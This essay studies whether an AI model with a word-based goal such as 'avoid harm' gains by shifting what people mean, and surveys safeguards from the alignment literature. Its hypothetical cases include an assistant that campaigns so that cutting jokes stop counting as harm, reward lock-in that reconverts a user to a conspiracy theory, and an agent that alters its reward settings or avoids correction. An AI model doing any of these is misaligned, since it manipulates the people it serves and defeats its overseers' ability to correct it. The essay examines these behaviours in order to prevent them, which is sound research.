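In 1973, the philosopher Gareth Evans gave the best-known example of a name accidentally changing its reference. "Madagascar", or some earlier form of the name, once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard, and the name came to refer to the island. This happened even though each speaker could have met Kripke's requirement of intending to use the name as others did.

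Polo's mistake alone probably did not change what "Madagascar" refers to, since *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, long after his death in 1324. The paper also compares the case with one of Kripke's, in which people know Gödel only as the man who proved a certain theorem, but another man really proved it. When those people say "Gödel", they still refer to Gödel. The paper explains the difference by distinguishing beliefs and intentions about a particular thing from those about whatever fits a description. Europeans who used "Madagascar" for the island had that particular island in mind. By analogy, an assistant that got people to call particular divisions of money "fair", day after day, might be more likely to change what the word refers to than one that spread a false general claim about fairness.

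Santambrogio argues instead, in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, that no name changed its reference, because Europeans in effect created a new name that sounded like the old one. On this view, an instruction that contained the old name would still concern the mainland, however many people used the new one. An assistant could then create a second word "fair", with a standard that is easier to meet, without changing the word in its goal. It would be hard to tell from recorded speech which of the two words someone was using.

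A separate question is how small a change in usage could affect reference. Dorr and Hawthorne (2011), in *Semantic Plasticity*, contrast two models. On the patchwork model, a word would keep the same meaning across a range of slightly different circumstances and then switch. On the plasticity model, its meaning would vary almost continuously. Words like "salad" and "baldness", which are among their examples, have very many candidate meanings that differ only slightly. For "baldness", these could be different amounts of hair at which baldness begins. *Semantic Plasticity and Speech Reports* (2014) raises the problem that if no candidate is much more suitable than its neighbours, the one a word expresses seems to depend very sensitively on the exact state of the world.

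That makes even ordinary remarks hard to justify. For example, we might say that if Sally had come to the restaurant, she would have asked for salad. But if her coming would have slightly changed how people spoke, "salad" might have had a different meaning, and she would have asked for something slightly different. Dorr and Hawthorne discuss what words would have meant in other circumstances, not how meanings change over time, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a word that an assistant influences.

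Suppose two people divide £100, and the share of speakers who call the division fair falls by five percentage points for every extra pound that the richer person gets. At £60 to £40, half of speakers call it fair. An assistant then makes everyone slightly more lenient, so that the share rises by five points at every division near the boundary. Half of speakers now call £61 to £39 fair. If reference followed the majority exactly, a division of £60.50 to £39.50 would have become fair. On the patchwork model, the change might make no difference to what "fair" refers to, or it might trigger a sudden switch. In either case, people could not easily observe when reference had moved.

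### Whether later usage can settle what a word means now

On some views, later usage can affect what words referred to earlier. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, holds that what speakers mean now depends partly on future usage, as well as on the past practices and physical surroundings that Kripke and Putnam had stressed.

Suppose people today have never considered whether publishing a convincing fake video of someone is harm. Ten years later, after much argument, they all agree that it is. They might naturally say that such videos were harm all along and people had failed to see it. On Jackman's view, they could be right even if nothing in today's usage settles the question. Critics object that speakers do not believe the future can affect what they mean. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman replies that these critics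 confuse people's general beliefs about meaning with how people report what others said and thought.

This seems to give a steering assistant even more to gain. If it persuaded people to exclude fake videos from "harm", its instruction might turn out never to have covered them. But the gain is limited, because on Jackman's account changes in usage help to settle earlier meaning only when they are epistemically motivated (people think the new use is more correct), not when they are pragmatically motivated (people find the new use convenient). Jackman's *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use* also defends a normative relation between use and meaning, which leaves room for speakers to use a word incorrectly.

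If people came to use "harm" more narrowly only because they had heard an assistant do so, as with "mug", they would not be responding to reasons, and the change should not count. The case is harder if the assistant chose sound arguments because they raised its score. Its listeners would then have changed their usage for good reasons, though the assistant may have left out other reasons.

### Why "water" may hold where "fair" gives way

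There is a strong case that the reference of some words is much easier to steer than that of others. Speakers have long applied a natural-kind word such as "water" to samples that share a chemical structure, whether or not anyone knows that structure. If an assistant convinced everyone that a lake of XYZ was water, they would be mistaken, like Putnam's English speaker of 1750.

"Fair" has no such samples with a hidden structure for experts to examine. The word could express many possible standards, and slightly stricter or looser ones seem about equally suitable. The obvious candidate for what selects among them is how people use the word. If usage mostly determines the standard, an assistant that changes usage for long enough will also change what the word refers to. Telling the assistant to do what is really fair would then offer little more protection than telling it to do what people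 call fair.

The meaning of "harm" depends only partly on usage. A word that no longer covered lead poisoning would hardly still be "harm" in our sense, but whether "harm" covers humiliating remarks, strict diets and lost bets depends on usage, much as "fair" does. An assistant would therefore find it easier to change whether insults count as harm than whether poisoning does. A goal tied to what "harm" refers to would protect people best in cases like poisoning, where the physical evidence is also clearest.

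The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* cites evidence that even chemists vary in their use of the natural kind term "water". A chemist who asks for a warm water bath will accept an ordinary mixture of isotopes, but one running an isotope-sensitive experiment will not. The case of "Madagascar" also shows that a word tied to one thing in the world can come to refer to another. If people applied "water" to XYZ for several centuries, and mostly dealt with XYZ, the word might well come to refer to it.

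A moral realist, by contrast, can hold that "fair" refers to a real property that whole societies have failed to recognise. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, distinguishes epistemic amelioration, where people better understand what a word already picks out, from semantic amelioration, where they change what it picks out. When a society stops calling slavery fair, a realist will say that it has learned something about fairness. If so, an assistant that made people more lenient about what they call fair would have led them into error without lowering the standard in its own goal. A designer who relied on this would be assuming a disputed theory of ethics.

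### Whether an AI's own words count as usage

So far, the assistant could change usage only by changing how people speak. If its own output also counted as usage, it could change usage by producing text. Suppose people call cruel jokes harm in 70% of their statements about them, assistants do so in all of theirs, and assistants produce a fifth of all such statements. The overall share is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%, although no person speaks differently.

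It is disputed whether a language model's words mean anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, who has read a single sentence, which falsely credits the mathematician Peano with one of Gödel's proofs. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, so the name refers to Peano even though Luke knows almost nothing about him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, the name would not refer to anyone, because no chain of speakers of the kind Kripke described would link it to Peano, as one does for Luke. The names in a model's training text are linked to people in the same way as Luke's. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer, provided that the model belongs to the speech community, and they find the usual reasons for excluding it unconvincing.

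Ostertag replies that history alone can't fix reference. Every molecule of water contains oxygen, so speakers who encountered H2O always encountered oxygen too. The history of the word "water" therefore can't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Speakers must also meet Kripke's condition on intention, and it is an open question whether a model can intend anything. Ostertag allows that the opposite conclusion could follow if models do have such intentions, or if Cappelen and Deutsch are right that reference needs no deference.

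Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that a model has no such intention, so nothing determines which it means. If Sita is repeating a sentence she overheard, she can defer to the original speaker, who meant one or the other, but they think such cases are rare. By the same argument, if a model calls a division "fair", nothing determines whether it means equal shares or shares according to need, so its output could not support one sense over the other.

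Even on this view, an assistant could change the language through its readers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people find an assistant's outputs meaningful and can learn truths from them. If a reader takes "fair" in those outputs to mean equal shares, and then uses it that way in conversation, the reader has all the intentions the theory requires.

Mandelkern and Linzen's view also doesn't imply that the assistant's statements should count equally with human ones. Luke's word refers to Peano because he borrows a reference that other people have established, and his mistake doesn't change that reference. A model's word "harm" could likewise refer to harm even if the model's usage did not affect what the word covers. Han reaches a similar position from the study of language change. On Han's account, a model alters which words and uses people encounter, but people still select the ones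 they adopt. The extra six percentage points in the example would therefore change the language only if people began to speak that way themselves.

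## Which usage a deferential goal should answer to

Even if a model's own output does not count as usage, the designer has to decide whose usage does, and at what time. In the goal "avoid harm", "harm" could mean what the assistant's users mean by it or what everyone who speaks the language means by it. It could also mean what those people meant before the assistant's release, what they mean today, or what they will mean in ten years. A bad choice can reward the assistant for changing the word's meaning, or keep that meaning fixed when people have good reason to change it.

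If the goal depends only on how the assistant's own users speak, it can shift when some of them leave, even if nobody speaks differently. A designer can prevent this by choosing a fixed population that includes people who never use the assistant, but it is harder to choose which point in time the usage should come from.

### Eight objectives for one kind of joke

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI that serves a person whose evaluations can change. They suggest that the same model could describe a group's changing values, so it also suits a community's use of a word.

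Suppose an assistant writes jokes for ten periods. A period of safe jokes earns 3 points. A period of cutting jokes earns 5, minus 10 if the jokes count as harm. People call cutting jokes harm at the start, and would go on doing so without the assistant. The assistant can spend one period on a campaign that permanently persuades them otherwise. A period of campaigning earns nothing, and neither does a period of silence. The best plan then depends on which usage decides what counts as harm:

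| Usage that decides | Name of the objective | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Usage at each moment | Real-time reward | Campaign first, then cutting jokes (45 points) |
| Usage at the end | Final reward | Nine periods of cutting jokes, with the campaign at any point (45) |
| Usage at the start | Initial reward | Safe jokes throughout (30) |
| Usage at each moment, with no credit for later periods | Myopic reward | Safe jokes throughout (30) |
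| Usage as it would have become without the assistant | Natural shifts reward | Safe jokes throughout (30) |
| Usage at each moment, but the assistant may not affect usage | Constrained real-time reward | Safe jokes throughout (30), if these leave usage alone |
| Usage of idealised speakers | Privileged reward | Safe jokes throughout (30) if idealised speakers call cutting jokes harm, otherwise cutting jokes throughout (50) |
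| Every usage people could come to have, each of which must rate the plan at least as highly as silence | ParetoUD | Safe jokes, with at most three periods of cutting jokes |

The assistant gains from the campaign under both real-time and final reward. The campaign has to come first under real-time reward, but under final reward the assistant can write nine periods of cutting jokes and then persuade people that they were harmless. Carroll and colleagues consider final reward even more permissive than real-time reward, because it leaves out what people thought earlier. In their example, Bob comes to believe a conspiracy theory, and final reward favours converting him even over a single step, since he approves of the conversion afterwards.

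None of the other six objectives rewards the campaign here, but Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight can either reward undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. Myopic reward, for instance, still favours clickbait.

### Why usage at the start can still reward influence

Fixing the goal to people's initial usage seems to leave the assistant nothing to gain from later changes in usage, but it also prevents the goal from improving. In the town with lead paint, an assistant tied to the old use of "harm" would go on ignoring the paint after everyone else had learned that it was poisonous.

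The system may also try to stop other people from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, maximising initial reward means keeping him one. If he later recovers by chance, the optimal policy is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Initial reward can also favour moving people away from the usage it is based on, because how people use a word affects what they do. Suppose people call serious insults harm but not teasing, and a town has 100 serious insults a day. An assistant told to reduce harm persuades people to call teasing harm as well. Serious insults then become less acceptable and fall to 60 a day. Harm in the original sense has fallen by 40 percent, so the assistant gains from having changed how people use the word.

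In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. The best policy by the standard of his original ambition is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though as a poet he rates every step at −10. The change in his preferences doesn't help the AI; it only accompanies the life his earlier self wanted, whereas in the town the change in usage is what reduces the insults.

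### Usage as it would have become without the AI

The natural shifts objective follows changes in how people use the word "harm", but only changes that would have happened without the assistant, so the assistant gains nothing by campaigning to change the usage. If people would have stopped calling cutting jokes "harm" after five periods anyway, the assistant writes safe jokes for five periods and cutting jokes for the next five, earning 40 points.

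This objective gives up any improvement in usage that people would reach only with the AI's help. It also doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the AI. The constrained version rules out such cases by forbidding any effect on how people's evaluations develop, but it may also rule out nearly everything else. If even safe jokes slightly changed how people used "harm", the assistant would have to stay silent. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy this version allows is to do nothing.

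Armstrong and colleagues use the same kind of counterfactual to make goal-learning *uninfluenceable*, so that the goal depends only on facts the agent cannot change. For a word, their condition looks like this:

P(meaning given evidence) = sum over possible worlds of P(meaning given world) × P(world given evidence).

The assistant's actions can affect only the last term, by changing the evidence it sees. If the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that "harm" covers humiliating remarks, it should expect its estimate after asking someone to average 50%, no matter whom it chooses to ask.

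Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual method with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour ago can't change its goal. An agent told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own goal. The agent could also be told to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It could still put its own message inside, but it would learn nothing about its goal from that message.

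They show that this method works for any process of learning a goal. The designer chooses a default policy, and the agent's goal becomes whatever the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. They tested the method on the child who asks a parent which career to pursue, with going straight to the mother as the default. The right goal was therefore whatever the mother would say. The table gives the reward by that standard:

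| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the last case, the standard agent asked the father because he was nearer, and it expected to earn 5.2. When the parents disagreed, it pursued the wrong career. But the father's answer was wrong only because the researchers had chosen the mother's answer as the standard. The experiment shows that the method keeps an agent to a chosen standard, but it doesn't show how to choose one.

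### What uninfluenceable learning would need for a word

To apply this to "harm", the designer needs a fact about meaning that the assistant can't change. For natural-kind words like "water", what the word refers to may stay fixed whatever people say, and it could then serve as that fact. For "fair", and for much of what "harm" covers, the obvious candidates are a record of past usage and an estimate of what usage would have been without the assistant.

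A record of usage is easier to obtain, but it fixes the word's usage at the time the record was made. The estimate of counterfactual usage becomes harder to make as time passes. In ten years, people might ask whether deleting an AI companion that somebody has talked to every day is harm. If the counterfactual world has no such companions, its speakers may have no settled usage for the case. The designer could instead choose a default under which companions exist but express no views about the word "harm". The question would then have a clearer answer, but it would depend on the designer's choice of default.

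The assistant would also have to learn the fact correctly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine agents that treat the intended goal as a hidden fact and what people say as evidence about it. Because the agent can't observe the goal directly, the designer has to specify how people's statements relate to it. A standard assumption is that people pursue the goal more or less rationally, but this does not describe people the agent has already influenced.

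Suppose an assistant thinks a broad and a narrow meaning of "harm" are equally likely, and assumes that a speaker's verdict fits the true meaning 80% of the time. It persuades a speaker to say that a remark is not harm, when the remark would be harm only under the broad meaning. If the assistant ignores its influence on the verdict, it becomes 80% confident of the narrow meaning. But if its persuasion would have produced the same verdict under either meaning, it should stay at 50%. Uninfluenceable learning therefore depends on the assistant having an accurate model of its own influence.

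With the counterfactual method, designers don't have to specify this relation by hand, as long as the agent can learn how people form their goals and people form them the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Everitt and colleagues note the drawback that the agent may ignore a correction people make if they wouldn't have made it in the counterfactual world. If the assistant had helped the town discover lead poisoning, its own goal might still not account for the paint until the year when people would have discovered the poisoning without its help.

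### Following present usage without credit for changing it

Another method lets the goal follow actual usage while leaving later changes out of the agent's planning. In *current-reward optimisation*, an agent at step k scores all future states by the reward function it has now. If S is the state of the world and Θ (capital theta) the reward function, it maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

An agent maximising real-time reward would use Θₖ₊₁ for the next state, Θₖ₊₂ for the one after, and so on. An assistant that instead used the current Θₖ for every future state would judge its plans for the year by today's use of "harm", then judge them again next month by that month's use.

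Everitt and colleagues show that the result depends on how the agent predicts its own later behaviour. In their example, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function rewards rocks. The agent can get this corrected by visiting the user, and it can also change the reward settings itself.

- An ordinary agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn rewards, and collects both.
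- One kind of current-reward agent foresees that a correction would change what it does later. It avoids the user and collects rocks.
- Another kind plans as if it would always act on its present reward function. It has no reason to avoid the user or to alter the settings, so it gets corrected on its way and collects diamonds.

An assistant that avoids the user would try to stop people from changing how they use "harm", because a change would make its later self work against its present goal. An assistant that disregards future changes would neither resist nor encourage them. It has to estimate what would happen if it kept following today's usage, even though it will actually follow the usage people adopt later.

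Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Their guarantee depends on this assumption, which doesn't hold for the use of a public word. In the town with the insults, people's use of "harm" affected how they treated each other, so even an assistant that judged every plan by today's usage could gain by changing how people used the word.

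Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove this gain as well. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, and users' preferences are among their examples. Their method scores an action a by

U(a, Z(ā)),

where U is the total reward, ā is a default action and Z(ā) is how the delicate part would have developed after the default action. The rest of the world responds to a. If the town's use of "harm" is the delicate part, the calculation holds it at its default course, and the 40 insults that disappeared because of the new usage earn the assistant nothing.

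The designer has to estimate that default course. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. For "harm", the designer could simulate usage under a trusted policy, apply a rule for how usage normally changes, or assume that it stays as it is. But beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the score. A trial could show how usage develops without the assistant, or what happens when the assistant changes usage, but not what effects the assistant would have had if usage had stayed on its default course. The score therefore has to come from a simulation or further assumptions.

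In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still standing there even after a push. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. A comparable assistant wouldn't persuade people that cutting jokes are harmless, but would write such jokes if people came to that view on their own.

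It would also write them if it had changed people's minds by accident, since the agent that pushes someone in by a random error then takes the short path too. This matters more for words than in the path example, because an assistant may often change usage without trying.

Farquhar and colleagues also used Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests as delicate. Over 100 runs, the new objective slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Interests still changed, but the simulation is built so that they change somewhat even when recommendations are random. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences might be fairly stable, since they already withstand competing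 pressures. The use of "fair" might also be stable, though perhaps less so if most people talk to the same few assistants.

### Idealised speakers and unanimous approval

A designer might prefer to tie the goal to what people would call harm if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them carefully. Carroll and colleagues place Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, among goals of this kind. Such a goal would have covered the lead paint from the beginning. The assistant could not lower the standard by persuading actual speakers, since their verdicts would only be evidence of what idealised speakers would say.

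Choosing the idealisation is difficult. People who hear the same arguments about fairness in a different order might reach different views, and fully informed people might still disagree about whether equal shares or need should come first. If the assistant itself works out what idealised speakers would say, its own assumptions may determine the answer. Carroll and colleagues add that even with the right standard, an AI may gain by moving actual people away from it, just as an AI that served Derek's ambition would make him averse to poetry.

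ParetoUD avoids choosing among standards by allowing a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every evaluation the person could come to have. It then rules out any policy that another permitted policy beats under at least one of those evaluations and matches or beats under the rest. In the joke example, each period of cutting jokes in place of safe ones lowers the total by 8 points under the strict usage and raises it by 2 under the lenient one. With three such periods, the totals are 6 and 36, both better than silence. With four, the strict total would be −2. So even this cautious rule permits some of what the strict speakers call harm, provided the safe jokes make up for it.

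If there were no safe jokes to write, the assistant would have to say nothing. The rule also becomes stricter as an assistant becomes more persuasive. An assistant that could persuade people to use "harm" in stranger ways would have to satisfy those uses too, because the rule covers every use that people could come to adopt.

### When changing a word is an improvement

Some changes in usage are improvements, but all these safeguards treat change as something to avoid or ignore. In the 1970s, American feminists introduced the term "sexual harassment" for conduct that many women had suffered at work without a shared name for it. Smyth, in *The New Philosopher-Kings*, describes this as adding a concept, not revising an old one. Even so, a new name can change how people apply an old word, by making it easier to see that a supervisor's repeated advances are a harm and not a compliment.

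An assistant tied to the usage of 1970 could have missed this improvement. One tied to the usage that would have developed without AI would have caught up, because the campaigners didn't need an AI. But if women had first recognised the pattern when an assistant helped them compare their experiences, an assistant with that second goal might have missed the improvement too. ParetoUD might have blocked a warning about such a supervisor, because under a usage that didn't count his conduct as harmful, the warning would have had a downside and no benefit.

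*Conceptual engineering* is the deliberate assessment and improvement of concepts. Haslanger, a leading advocate, asks what the point of having a concept is, and whether another would serve our legitimate purposes better. Her eventual aim for social concepts is greater justice. On this view, people's narrower use of "harm" in the past is not by itself a reason to keep using it that way.

Cappelen, in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, supports such projects but doubts that anyone can control the results. He gives three reasons:

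- What a word means depends partly on its history, which nobody can change.
- It also depends on how people use the word over time, in literally billions of speech events.
- Even if we knew all these facts, we wouldn't know how they combine to determine what the word means.

These reasons offer less protection against an assistant than they seem to. An assistant that talks to hundreds of millions of people takes part in a significant share of the speech events. And if its goal follows usage, it only has to change people's verdicts, which it can observe, so it doesn't need to know how usage determines meaning.

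Cappelen also argues that people can keep talking about the same topic while a word's meaning changes. For example, people can still disagree about families with those who spoke before a change in what "family" picks out. He attributes this continuity to the causal links between stages and the interests of the people interpreting them, not to a constant function. This helps explain how a broader use of "harm" can still be about harm. But continuity of topic gives a designer little protection, because an assistant could also lead people to a far more lenient use through small, connected steps.

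Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, reply that societies can decide how much control over concepts to allow. Medicine already allows a good deal, since the World Health Organization regularly revises a classification of diseases that doctors, lawyers and insurers share. Victor Klemperer's record of the language of Nazi Germany gives a darker example. Over twelve years, newspapers, broadcasts and schoolbooks kept applying "heroism" to soldiers, and the word came to mean little besides military daring without anyone having to define it that way. An assistant that kept applying "harm" to some acts and not others could affect usage in much the same way.

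Queloz and Bieber conclude that it is good for concepts to be hard to control, because anyone who could control them might abuse that power. A government that could change what people mean by "legitimate" could produce the consent that is supposed to restrain it. Control is a matter of degree, and they accept that a society may have good reasons to allow some.

### What separates offering a concept from steering

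A steering assistant and the campaigners against sexual harassment both try to change how people speak. One possible difference is that the campaigners gave reasons. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, argues that conceptual engineers must give people reasons to accept a new concept, and that greater precision or consistency is usually not enough. Smyth holds that these reasons must connect with reasons the users already have. On his view, some changes are wrong even if they would produce more good than the alternatives.

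Requiring reasons for a change in usage would rule out repetition of the kind Klemperer described, but not the selective use of sound arguments. It would also rule out much harmless language change, since people pick up words from their friends without any argument. And reasons can't be fully separated from power. Queloz and Bieber point out that even good arguments persuade partly through things like charisma, and that if we rejected every concept that had spread partly through somebody's power, we would have none left.

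Another possible test is whether people consented to the change. Kitsik, in *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, argues that people could reasonably object when someone reshapes their concepts for their own good without consulting them, because this can violate their sovereignty over how they form beliefs. The assistant that reduced insults by broadening "harm" fails this test, even though the town may be better off.

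But consent is hard to obtain for a change that people don't notice, and hardly anyone in the picture-guessing experiment noticed that the AI's vocabulary followed a pattern. One user's consent also doesn't cover the people who later pick up the word from that user. Consent given afterwards is weak evidence that the change was good, because the converted Bob would give it too. Requiring consent beforehand would prevent some good changes, such as those people appreciate only once they have the new concept.

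A proposal to change how people use a word isn't illegitimate just because the proposer gains from it. The women who campaigned against sexual harassment stood to gain from the new term. The source of the gain matters more. The campaigners would gain only if supervisors stopped harassing them, whereas the assistant that campaigns for cutting jokes gains because the same jokes no longer count as harm. A useful test is therefore whether the proposer would still gain if people adopted the new usage and nothing else changed. The joke-writing assistant would, so it fails. The campaigners pass, and so does the assistant that reduced insults. But that assistant never asked the town, so the test can't replace consent.

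A designer can control what an AI gains more directly than what a person gains. A company could score its assistant against a dated record of how people use "harm", exclude any benefit from changing that usage, and update the record through a separate process. The assistant could then suggest a new distinction and explain its reasons, but it would gain nothing if people accepted it.

Queloz and Bieber propose three checks on any body with power over concepts: it should work within a restricted domain, declare its changes openly and answer to people who can remove those in charge. A company could publish which cases each update changed and let an elected panel approve the changes. Restricting the domain would be harder. A medical body can decide which doses count as toxic, but "harm" also applies to jokes, diets and quarrels. A panel that ruled on all of them would have much of the power that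 Queloz and Bieber don't want anyone to have.
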